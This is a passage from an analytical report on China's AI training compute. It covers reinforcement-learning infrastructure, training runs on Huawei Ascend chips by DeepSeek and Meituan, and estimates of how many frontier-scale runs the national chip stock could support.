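After each update, the trainer has to send the new parameters to the rollout chips. *StreamRL* gives a transfer time of under 10 seconds, or less than 2% of each iteration, for a 72-billion-parameter model and an 80 Gb/s link between data centres. A transfer that fast is possible only if each parameter takes up little more than one byte. In BF16, which uses two bytes per parameter, it would take about 14 seconds. Over the same link, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take 67 seconds at one byte each and 134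 seconds in BF16.

Such delays are tolerable when an iteration lasts many minutes. There is little traffic in the other direction, because 10 million tokens of finished rollouts take up only about 40 MB at four bytes per token. Pre-training over the same link would be impractical. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training steps took about 20 seconds each, and two data centres that each trained a copy of the model would have to exchange gradients as large as the parameters at every step.

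Waiting is a bigger problem. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the rollout chips wait for the updated model, and the trainer waits for enough rollouts. If generation takes ten minutes and training takes four, each iteration takes at least 14 minutes. Asynchronous systems run both at once, which would cut this to about ten, but the trainer then learns from rollouts produced by a slightly older version of the model. In *RollArt*'s example, the rollouts are one update old. As rollouts get older, they reflect the current model's behavior less closely, which makes the update less reliable.

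A few very long answers can also leave chips idle. *DynaResize* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) moves GPUs between rollouts and training during the run, and reports a 33% shorter total time than with the best fixed division. This works less well with different kinds of chip, because an H20 is slow at training, and an Ascend that joins a group of Nvidia trainers needs a different communication library and its own kernels.

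Even the rollout chips may be of several kinds. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes dividing work among them as an unresolved problem, because they differ in computing speed, memory bandwidth and price.

The last difficulty is that different chips can round numbers differently. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each token's probability during training with its probability when the model generated it. If the two steps run on chips that round differently, these probabilities can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive, because a tiny difference in the router's scores can send a token to another expert. The mismatch can be larger when the number formats differ. DeepSeek trains in FP8, for example, but according to Cunningham it has run its models on the 910C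 by converting them to INT8, a format that stores whole numbers in 8 bits.

The trainer can reduce the problem by recalculating the original probabilities on its own chips. That takes an extra forward pass over every rollout, which adds about a third to the trainer's arithmetic. It also doesn't change the text, which the model generated with the other chip's rounding.

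## Large training runs attempted on Chinese chips

Rollouts, experiments and inference can run on whatever chips a company has, but pre-training a large model still needs one big, uniform cluster. Leading Chinese developers have usually used Nvidia chips for this, but a few have tried Chinese chips. DeepSeek's attempt reportedly failed in 2025. Meituan says that in 2026 it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

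### DeepSeek's R2 and the early Ascend models

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to its reasoning model R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and the training failed even though Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend for inference, and missed R2's planned May release. The type and number of Ascend chips and the stage at which training failed remain undisclosed.

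Running finished models on Ascend had been much easier. According to a book on the history of Ascend, cited in Cailian Press's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), Huawei and DeepSeek set up and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips for V3 and R1 in about three days around the Chinese New Year of 2025.

Huawei engineers trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model about the size of R1, on some 6,000 Ascend 910Bs in the same year, so the chips could support a run of this kind. But Huawei had simulated thousands of designs for Pangu and picked one to suit the chip. DeepSeek's training methods relied on FP8, which the 910B and 910C don't support, and on software its engineers had written for Nvidia chips. These differences may explain why DeepSeek's attempt failed, but this is a guess.

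Other companies had claimed success before DeepSeek's attempt. In September 2024, China Telecom released TeleChat2-115B, a dense model with 115 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware. Training it on the reported 10 trillion tokens takes about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. The speech-technology company iFlytek built a cluster of about 10,000 Ascend chips with Huawei in 2023. It says it trained Spark X1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, entirely on Chinese hardware. The AI developer Zhipu made the same claim in January 2026 for GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters.

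These claims come from the companies themselves and don't include running times, so they can't be used to work out how efficiently the chips ran. TeleChat2 was also easier to train than R2 because it was a dense model. Some smaller projects used both Ascend and Nvidia chips. The training code for *Long-VITA* (2025), a model for text, images and video with fewer than 20 billion parameters, was first written for Ascend and later adapted for GPUs.

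### What Ascend did for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and reports disagree about whether Ascend chips were used to train it. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported some use of Ascend in training, but that Huawei didn't specify a stage in its statement. Shen (2026) writes in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that the larger version, V4-Pro, used Chinese chips only for inference.

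Both reports could be right, because a company that used Ascend chips to generate rollouts could truthfully call the work either inference or training. Cunningham concludes that the available evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for any of V4's pre-training. In November, Cailian Press still described inference as DeepSeek's main use for Ascend chips.

DeepSeek's prices also reflect its reliance on Ascend for inference. According to Cailian Press, the company said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many V4-Pro requests it could serve. It expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume in the second half of 2026.

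### Post-training V4-Pro in Shenzhen

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a research team had post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips. The team came from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. The team later reported an MFU of 34%.

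The model needs at least 400 dies to hold it during training, so a cluster of 1,000 was more than large enough, whether the announced figure refers to dies or complete chips.

The amount of training appears to have been small. *SLAI T-Rex*, the project's technical report, describes a set of 10,000 worked examples for fine-tuning. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total 100 million tokens, less than two of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training batches. An earlier stage of training on operations-research texts would add to this. V4-Pro's average score on operations-research tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, so the chips evidently computed useful updates.

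The 800-step stability test was smaller still and used the smaller V4-Flash model on 64 chips. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took more than 200,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Post-training also starts from a finished model, whereas pre-training starts from random parameters, and a small numerical error can build up over weeks.

### LongCat-2.0

Three and a half weeks after the Shenzhen announcement, Meituan released LongCat-2.0 and said that it had carried out the whole of its training on Chinese chips, including pre-training. The mixture-of-experts model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card that accompanied the release, pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives:

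6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

This is three times the arithmetic used to train DeepSeek-V3 and just over a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B in 2024. The number of parameters active for each token varies from 33 billion to 56 billion, because some experts do no computation and return simple tokens, such as punctuation, unchanged. Cunningham estimates that training would have taken 33 times as much arithmetic if every token had used all 1.6 trillion parameters.

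Meituan said the cluster had 50,000 Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's blog post by the web browser maker Tabbit, gives more than 50,000 chips and more than a month of training. Meituan did not disclose the chip, its maker, the exact running time, or how much time was lost to failures.

Much of the engineering dealt with a shortage of memory. Each accelerator had less than the 80 GB of an H800, according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*. Meituan divided the work using tensor, pipeline, data and expert parallelism, as well as context parallelism, which splits a long text among chips. It also spread out a 135-billion-parameter table of common short token sequences, which increases what the model can store while adding little computation. When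 an accelerator ran out of memory, the software automatically moved some of its data elsewhere.

Meituan grouped the accelerators into superpods of up to 48 machines, with fast links inside each superpod and an Ethernet-based network between superpods. Tabbit reports that this arrangement raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. Some of the training used texts of a million tokens, and Meituan spread each of these over more than 512 accelerators.

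The training run produced a usable model, LongCat-2.0. Meituan reported that it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. LongCat-2.0 did worse than GPT-5.5 on several tests of general knowledge and reasoning. In independent tests, it performed at around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Cunningham, well below the leading models. Before the release, developers used it heavily under the name Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

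The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that the model wasn't yet available to download, which made independent checks difficult. Meituan has since published the parameters, so anyone can now test the model, but testing can't confirm which chips trained it.

### How fast LongCat-2.0's accelerators worked

Sources differ by a factor of 24 on how much accelerator time the run used. The version of the model card from before Meituan published the parameters gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while i-SCOOP gives millions of accelerator-days. Only days make sense, because a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would use up 10 million hours in just over eight days, and the run took more than a month. Finishing in 10 million hours would also have required each accelerator to deliver 280 TFLOP/s, or 85% of the Ascend 910B's estimated peak.

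The table shows what different totals would mean for 50,000 accelerators. The last column gives the number of H800s that would do the same work in the same time, running at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3.

| Accelerator-days | Running time | TFLOP/s per accelerator | Share of a 910B's peak | Equivalent number of H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 30 days | 78 | 24% | 11,400 |
| 1.7 million | 34 days | 69 | 21% | 10,000 |
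| 2 million | 40 days | 58 | 18% | 8,500 |
| 3 million | 60 days | 39 | 12% | 5,700 |

If "millions" means at least two million, each accelerator delivered at most about 58 TFLOP/s, averaged over the whole run. Huawei got almost exactly the same speed from each 910B with Pangu Ultra MoE. At that speed, 50,000 Chinese accelerators would have done the work of about 8,500 H800s. Meituan's figures are all rounded or given as minimums, so the true speed could be somewhat higher.

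Cunningham estimates that Meituan's run took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days. The estimate assumes an MFU of 30%, taken from Huawei's Pangu run, and goodput of 40% to 75%. With a 910B's peak of 330 TFLOP/s, those assumptions give a range of 31 to 59 days. The estimate shows that Meituan's account is plausible, but it can't independently confirm an MFU of 30%, because it assumes that figure.

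xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, repeats a claim from a Chinese article that Meituan raised its MFU by a factor of 1.5 to over 30%. The starting point would then have been about 20%, close to the 18.9% from which Huawei started with Pangu.

An MFU of 30% could be consistent with a run of two million accelerator-days, depending on what Meituan counts as useful arithmetic. A 910B at 30% of its peak delivers 99 TFLOP/s during training. The simple formula gives an average of 58 TFLOP/s, which would mean that the cluster lost about 40% of its time. But the same formula gives 17% for Pangu, compared with the 30% Huawei reported, probably in large part because the formula leaves out attention. If Meituan counts attention, its accelerators could have reached 30% with very little lost time.

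### Which chip Meituan used

The software Meituan used suggests that it trained on Huawei chips. Shen reports that the company credited Huawei's communication library, HCCL, with making training more stable. Observers disagree about which Ascend chip Meituan used.

Cunningham argues for the 910B, which has 64 GB of memory. A memory limit below 80 GB rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and the newer 950 series. Chinese media and many online commentators settled on the 910C instead. According to xyzlabs, they pointed to the speed of the network connections and to the 64 GB of memory on each of the 910C's two dies.

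If Meituan counted dies, as the Shenzhen team did, "50,000 accelerators" would mean about 25,000 complete 910Cs, and the two views would be easier to reconcile. The size of the superpods supports this reading, since Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has exactly 48 servers. About 65 of these systems would hold 25,000 chips, far fewer than Huawei had deployed by September 2025.

The analyst TP Huang took Meituan's run as proof that Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoDs can train large models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*. Meituan is unlikely to have used those systems, because their chips have too much memory to fit its description and Huawei only began mass-producing the first of them in early 2026. The 950DT, the version better suited to training, wasn't due until the end of the year.

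| Possible hardware | Memory per accelerator | Share of 16-bit peak at 58 TFLOP/s | Total rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Ascend 910Bs | 64 GB | 18% | 16,700 H100e |
| 25,000 Ascend 910Cs, counted as 50,000 dies | 64 GB | 15% | 19,200 H100e |
| 50,000 complete Ascend 910Cs | 128 GB | 8% | 38,400 H100e |
| 50,000 Ascend 950PRs | 128 GB | 12% | about 25,000 H100e |

Only the first two possibilities fit the memory limit, and they lead to similar conclusions about training capacity. The cluster had a rated speed of 17,000 to 19,000 H100-equivalents but did the work of about 8,500 H800s, or 11,400 if the run took only 30 days. Using DeepSeek's V3 run as the baseline, the cluster therefore delivered 45% to 70% of what its rating would suggest. Pangu Ultra MoE, at 50% to 60%, falls in the same range.

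If the chips were 910Cs, each complete chip delivered about 116 TFLOP/s in a 40-day run, or a third of an H800's speed. That is less than half of the 260 TFLOP/s implied by the Shenzhen team's MFU. Some of the difference may come from how the two teams counted useful arithmetic. The rest would be speed lost in running tens of thousands of chips for weeks, including time lost to failures.

### What "no rollbacks" means

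Meituan says that training finished with no rollbacks and no "irrecoverable loss spikes", meaning sudden jumps in prediction error from which the model can't recover. Some hardware almost certainly still failed during the run. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour, or nearly 1,000 times in 40 days. Even at the unusually low rate that Meituan reported for LongCat-Flash, it would have had more than 60 faults.

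"Rollback" more likely means returning to a much older checkpoint because the model itself has gone wrong, which is worse than the usual restart from the latest checkpoint. Training for more than a month without a rollback would be good evidence that the chips calculated correctly, but nobody outside Meituan has confirmed the claim.

Tabbit's summary describes several safeguards. Meituan again made its operations deterministic. To add up a long list of numbers, its software adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on in a fixed order, which also reduces rounding errors. Other software looks for accidentally flipped bits, reroutes traffic around faulty links and tests repaired links under load before using them again.

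According to Tabbit, these measures helped cut the failure rate by more than 70%. Without the starting rate, it is hard to judge how reliable the cluster was.

### LongCat-2.5

On November 2, 2026, Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters and can process images. Qin (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, reports that the company again used only Chinese chips for training. Meituan's self-reported scores for the model mostly fall between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

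Qin describes the new model as building on LongCat-2.0, which could mean either that Meituan repeated all of pre-training or that it continued from the earlier model. A middle stage of training covered several trillion tokens, with texts up to a million tokens long. At 48 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens would add about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of LongCat-2.0's total, not counting attention, which requires a lot of computation for texts this long.

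The accelerators' small memory was still a problem. Meituan rearranged the work so that most communication stayed inside a superpod. In one fine-tuning test with long texts, this and other changes made each accelerator 86% faster than with ordinary data parallelism. The test measured the gain from software and did not compare the chips' speed with Nvidia's.

### DeepSeek's plan for V5

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try training on Huawei chips again, by pre-training its next model, V5, on Ascend. Cailian Press reported the plan on November 3, citing several people in the industry. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats this report, so it adds no independent evidence. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

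The plan differs from September's reports that DeepSeek wanted its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs only for inference. DeepSeek may have changed its mind or may intend to use other chips for V5.

DeepSeek would be better prepared than it was with R2. The 950 series supports FP8, which DeepSeek already uses for training. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the software it had written for Nvidia chips, including its matrix routines, attention kernels and communication library, DeepEP. Huawei helped and gave DeepSeek access to the chip's low-level instructions.

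DeepSeek says its matrix software reached 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical BF16 speed under some conditions (Mynavi News, *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ*, 2026). If the chip's BF16 peak is about 500 TFLOP/s, this is around 70% of the speed an H100 achieves in plain matrix multiplication, although the 950DT's rated speed is only half the H100's. But when the Shenzhen team first profiled V4-Pro on the 910C, the main matrix-multiplication kernels together took up less than about a quarter of the computing time. Fast matrix routines don't shorten the rest of that time, or the time that chips spend waiting for one another.

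The two companies are also tuning the software for groups of 128 Ascend 950s. A pre-training run would need hundreds of such groups to work together.

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the training work of eight to ten 950DTs. Nvidia measured 1,648 TFLOP/s per GB300 for DeepSeek-V3, which would put the 950DT at about 165 to 205 TFLOP/s. At that speed, 50,000 of the chips could repeat LongCat-2.0's pre-training in about two weeks, and a run ten times as large would take around four months. No developer has yet reported a large training run on the Ascend 950 that could test these estimates.

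## Estimating the training capacity of the whole fleet

The number of chips China has and the speeds developers have reached in individual runs give a rough estimate of how much training those chips could do. A run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the size of LongCat-2.0's pre-training, is a convenient yardstick. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that size. According to Cunningham, the number has since become shorthand for frontier training.

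A strong model may need much less computation than the yardstick. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat-2.0, and estimates that pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the yardstick.

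Finishing the larger run in 90 days requires:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s delivered

### How many chips one run needs

Each cell below gives a low, a central and a high value.

| Chip | MFU | Goodput | Delivered TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 20%, 35%, 38% | 75%, 90%, 97% | 148, 312, 365 |
| A100 and A800 | 25%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 80%, 95% | 47, 100, 148 |
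| H20 | 30%, 50%, 60% | 60%, 80%, 95% | 27, 59, 84 |
| Ascend 910C | 12%, 25%, 34% | 60%, 80%, 95% | 55, 152, 245 |
| Ascend 910B, from LongCat-2.0 | 12%, 18%, 24% (with goodput) | – | 39, 58, 78 |
| Ascend 950DT, from Cunningham's model | – | – | 38, 113, 168 |

The H800's MFU values come from DeepSeek's three models. The H20's range runs from about what Ant Group measured to the generous 60% assumed earlier. The 910C's range runs from the public recipe to the optimized result in *SLAI T-Rex*. Its central value is below the optimized result because that result came from a small post-training project, which avoids many of the efficiency losses of a long run.

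The goodput values are mostly assumed. At Llama 3's failure rate, with fast checkpoints and two-minute recoveries, a cluster of 40,000 chips would lose about 6% of its time, and a cluster of 200,000 would lose about 21%. A run needs more of the weaker chips, so they get lower goodput values.

The 910B row avoids both assumptions. It divides LongCat-2.0's total arithmetic by three possible amounts of accelerator time, so it already includes every kind of loss, but it relies on Meituan's rounded figures and assumes the accelerators were 910Bs. It also doesn't depend on the chip's peak, which Epoch AI puts at 280 to 400 TFLOP/s depending on the version. The 910C's peak matters less. Epoch AI uses 780 to 800 TFLOP/s, and taking 800 instead of 760 would reduce the number of chips needed by only 5%.

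For the 950DT, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips could train a model like Kimi K3 in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The speeds in the table follow from those running times.

| Chip | Best case | Central | Worst case | Central case as share of supply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 35,000 | 41,000 | 87,000 | 35% | MFU measured on 2,048 chips; goodput assumed |
| A100 and A800 | 87,000 | 129,000 | 275,000 | 40% | Assumed |
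| H20 | 152,000 | 217,000 | 483,000 | 15% | Low MFU measured on up to 32 chips; rest assumed |
| Ascend 910C | 52,000 | 85,000 | 235,000 | 13% | MFU measured in a small project; goodput assumed |
| Ascend 910B | 165,000 | 222,000 | 330,000 | 37% | One run on 50,000 accelerators, developer's figures |
| Ascend 950DT | 76,000 | 113,000 | 338,000 | 35% | Modelled; no large run published |

Supply means every chip of that type that Chinese customers have bought or, for the 950DT, Huawei's expected 2026 output. If no time were lost to failures, about 37,600 H800s would be enough, or 145,000 H20s at an MFU of 60%.

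China has enough chips of each type for at least one such run, even in most of the worst cases. But in every central case except the H800's, the run would need a larger cluster than any Chinese developer has reported using for a completed run. LongCat-2.0's 50,000 accelerators would take about 13 months to do the same work.

### What the whole stock could do

The numbers of chips come from ChinaTalk's 2026 count of the stock, which relies partly on Epoch AI's sales estimates. The last column below shows how many 10²⁶-operation runs each group could complete in the same 90 days if every chip were training. The estimate uses the H800's utilization for smuggled and rented chips and assumes an MFU of 10% to 30% for the smaller Chinese makers' chips.

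| Group | Chips | Rated speed (H100e) | Runs: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 1.2, 2.5, 3.7 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.3, 2.8, 3.3 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 3.1, 6.9, 9.8 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 2.8, 7.7, 12.4 |
| Other Chinese chips | about 1.2 million | 204,000 | 0.9, 2.5, 4.5 |
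| Smuggled | – | 452,000 | 5.2, 10.9, 12.8 |
| Rented abroad | – | 1,026,000 | 11.8, 24.9, 29.1 |
| Total | – | about 2.8 million | 28, 61, 79 |

The total of 61 runs is a ceiling China could never reach, because it leaves no chips for inference and ignores who owns them. The table is more useful for comparing chip types. Huawei's two chip types together have more than three times the total rated speed of all the H20s, but only about one and a half times their delivered training speed. Per H100e, 910Cs do roughly 64% as much training as H800s, and H20s do about 127% as much.

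The assumption about smuggled and rented chips may be too favorable, because many of them are newer Blackwell chips, which are harder to run near their peak speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady MFU of 21% against the BF16 peak when pre-training a model on Nvidia's B300. The average over the whole run was 18%, because training was slow for a while after each restart. At that average, each B300 delivers about 405 TFLOP/s, or 178 TFLOP/s per H100e of rated speed. If all the smuggled and rented chips did no better, the central total would fall from 61 runs to about 46.

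Official Chinese figures offer a partial check on the count. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 exaflops at 16 bits by June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops, or about 1.05 million H100e, by the end of that year. A reader of ChinaTalk's count cited a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 from a government speech. If that figure is also at 16 bits, it equals 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

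The chips rented abroad are the largest group and one of the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the lower figure more likely. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection is weak if the whole run takes place in one foreign data centre, since only the training data and the finished model then have to cross the border. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out that Chinese rules on exporting user data may be a bigger obstacle. The American licensing rule of November 2026 is also an obstacle.

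### What Huawei's 2026 output adds

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e, up from about 530,000 H100e in 2025. Nvidia's output is about 23 million H100e.

Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which account for about 43% of the 880,000 H100e but are poorly suited to training. The rest, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, could complete about eight 10²⁶-operation runs in 90 days at the central speeds above. If each of the 880,000 H100e trained as well as an H800, they could complete 21.

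Huawei's output therefore adds only a little over a third of the training capacity implied by its H100e figure. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that the chips probably perform worse in practice than on paper.

Huawei may also have to stop making 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build this year's chips with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Growth in training capacity would then depend on the 950DT and its successors.

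### Four Ascends to one Nvidia chip, or ten?

According to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips, a ratio of four to one. Cunningham, writing in the newsletter Tech Buzz China, finds this reasonable for inference but not for training:

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per Nvidia chip |
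|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth, 950DT and GB300 | About 2 |
| Rated 16-bit speed, 910C and Blackwell | 2.9 to 3.2 |
| Rated speed, 950 series and Blackwell | 4.5 to 5.1 |
| Inference, 950DT and GB300 | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training, 910C or 950DT and GB300 | 8 to 10 |

The gap is wider in training because training depends more on arithmetic speed and on keeping the whole cluster synchronized. At the training ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s instead of 4,000. At the central estimate of the 910C's speed, DeepSeek's chips would need almost 16 months for a 10²⁶-operation run.

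The training ratio comes from a model, and published results are consistent with a much wider range. Nvidia measured 1,648 TFLOP/s per GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, while *Beam Model Technical Report* reports an average of 405 TFLOP/s per B300. The 910C reached 260 TFLOP/s in Shenzhen, but its throughput in LongCat-2.0's training run was about 116 TFLOP/s if Meituan used 910Cs and counted each die separately.

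| Nvidia result | Against the 910C at 260 TFLOP/s | Against the 910C at 116 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 at 1,648 TFLOP/s | 6.3 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| B300 at 405 TFLOP/s | 1.6 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

The fairest comparisons are between similar kinds of work. Nvidia's 1,648 and Shenzhen's 260 both come from carefully tuned software on relatively few chips, and their ratio is about six. The 405 and the 116 are both averages over long runs, and their ratio is 3.5. But the models and number formats differ within each pair, and the Beam run may have used its chips inefficiently.

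A ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 is therefore plausible for a developer that gets the most out of its GB300s. Such a developer would need about 11,600 GB300s for a 10²⁶-operation run at the speed implied by Cunningham's running times. A Chinese developer would need 46,000 Ascends for the same run at four to one, and 93,000 to 116,000 at eight or ten to one.

### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

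A second article from ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the work that Chinese chips do instead of counting the chips. It arrives at almost the same total:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running inference at any moment | Sum of estimated workloads | 237,000 H100e |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 H100e |
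| Usable hours per training chip | Four months × 80% | 2,336 a year |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 | 128,000 H100e |
| Minimum installed base | Inference plus training | 558,000 H100e |
| Whole stock | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million H100e |

ChinaTalk's estimate of 298 million hours starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3, which it multiplies by 1.5 because it thinks Chinese developers understate how much computing they use. It then adds up the likely training runs of five large companies, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-linked organizations, along with runs for image, video and self-driving models. The total allows for experiments and failed runs.

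The three percentages measure whether chips are in use, not their MFU. The 55% is the share of installed inference chips that are processing requests at a given moment. The 80% is the share of a training period in which the chips are running, which is closer to goodput. The 20% is meant to be the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at all. A chip can count as fully in use under all three definitions while delivering 10% of its peak.

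The training estimate needs no separate adjustment for model FLOP utilization (MFU), because DeepSeek's hours already reflect an MFU of about 35%. Dividing the 298 million hours by MFU would count that loss twice. At DeepSeek's speed, those hours amount to about 3.7 × 10²⁶ useful operations, so all the training that ChinaTalk attributes to China in a year equals fewer than four runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

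The four-month assumption matters more than the 80%. Using 60% instead of 80% raises the training pool from 128,000 to 170,000 H100e, and using 95% lowers it to 107,000. If the chips trained for eight months a year instead of four, 64,000 would do the same work. Leading developers probably keep their training chips busy for most of the year, since they run experiments between large runs.

The 20% is the weakest input. ChinaTalk based it on conversations and the range others commonly suggest, and acknowledges that the result is very sensitive to it. The implied stock is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

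ChinaTalk also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 figure already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs, yet ChinaTalk also lists idle training chips among its reasons for the 20% figure. On average over the year, only about 34,000 H100e would be training. Adding the 237,000 running inference gives 271,000 in use, which is about 10% of a stock of 2.8 million H100e and would be 20% only if the stock were about 1.4 million.

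The near-perfect agreement between ChinaTalk's two totals is therefore weak evidence for either of them. The 20% may also be out of date. In March 2025, ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* described a surplus that arose partly because many companies had rushed to build their own models and then stopped training new ones. ChinaTalk expected the surplus to end around the middle of 2025. By April 2026, DeepSeek was rationing access to V4-Pro because it was short of computing power, so a larger share of the best chips is probably in use now.

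### From the national stock to one run

Four deductions separate the stock from the chips available for a single frontier run.

These estimates include some chips that are not in use. Epoch AI counts chips sold, and new chips can take months to install. Old chips wear out, and ChinaTalk doesn't subtract them from its total. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, so the A100s that Chinese customers bought before October 2022 are near the end of their lifespan.

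Inference takes a large share of the rest, but estimates of that share vary widely. A Chinese government office says the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. A ChinaTalk reader calculated that, at ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, this would require 7.3 million H100e, far more than the entire stock. That rate is probably much too low for efficient models on well-run systems. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running DeepSeek-V4-Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, counting prompt tokens. At that rate, 470,000 to 720,000 Ascends could handle all 140 trillion.

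Demand for inference is also rising fast. ChinaTalk writes that the number of tokens processed worldwide has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew at that rate in 2026 without becoming more efficient, it would need about 2.2 million H100e of installed chips, nearly four-fifths of the stock ChinaTalk counted.

The remaining chips belong to many companies, and outsiders don't know how many each one has. Epoch AI (2026), for example, assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers without breaking them down by company. But a single buyer can account for most of a chipmaker's sales. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 main AI chips that Cambricon sold in 2024.

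Finally, developers need computing power for experiments and post-training. If the final run takes a fifth of a developer's yearly total, as Cunningham estimates, that equals using all of its training chips for 73 days. A 90-day run could therefore use about 81% of the chips. This means experiments limit how many large runs a developer can do in a year more than they limit the size of the largest run.

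All the shares in the next table are invented except the last, which follows from Cunningham's estimate. They show how quickly the deductions add up for the 910C.

| Step | Share kept | 910Cs left |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | – | 650,000 |
| Installed and working | 80% | 520,000 |
| Not needed for inference | 50% | 260,000 |
| Owned by the largest developer | 25% | 65,000 |
| Used in a 90-day final run | 81% | 53,000 |

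At the central speed of 152 TFLOP/s per chip, these 53,000 chips would complete about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. At the best speed of 245 TFLOP/s, they would just reach 10²⁶, and at the worst speed they would complete about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the training compute of LongCat-2.0. If the largest developer owned 10% of the available chips instead of 25%, it would complete only 4 × 10²⁵ operations even at the best speed.

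### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. All rows except the last assume that the entire stock of chips is used for training.

| Input | Range | 10²⁶-operation runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | – | 61 |
| MFU of all chips | Low to high values above | 35 to 71 |
| Goodput of all chips | Low to high values above | 50 to 68 |
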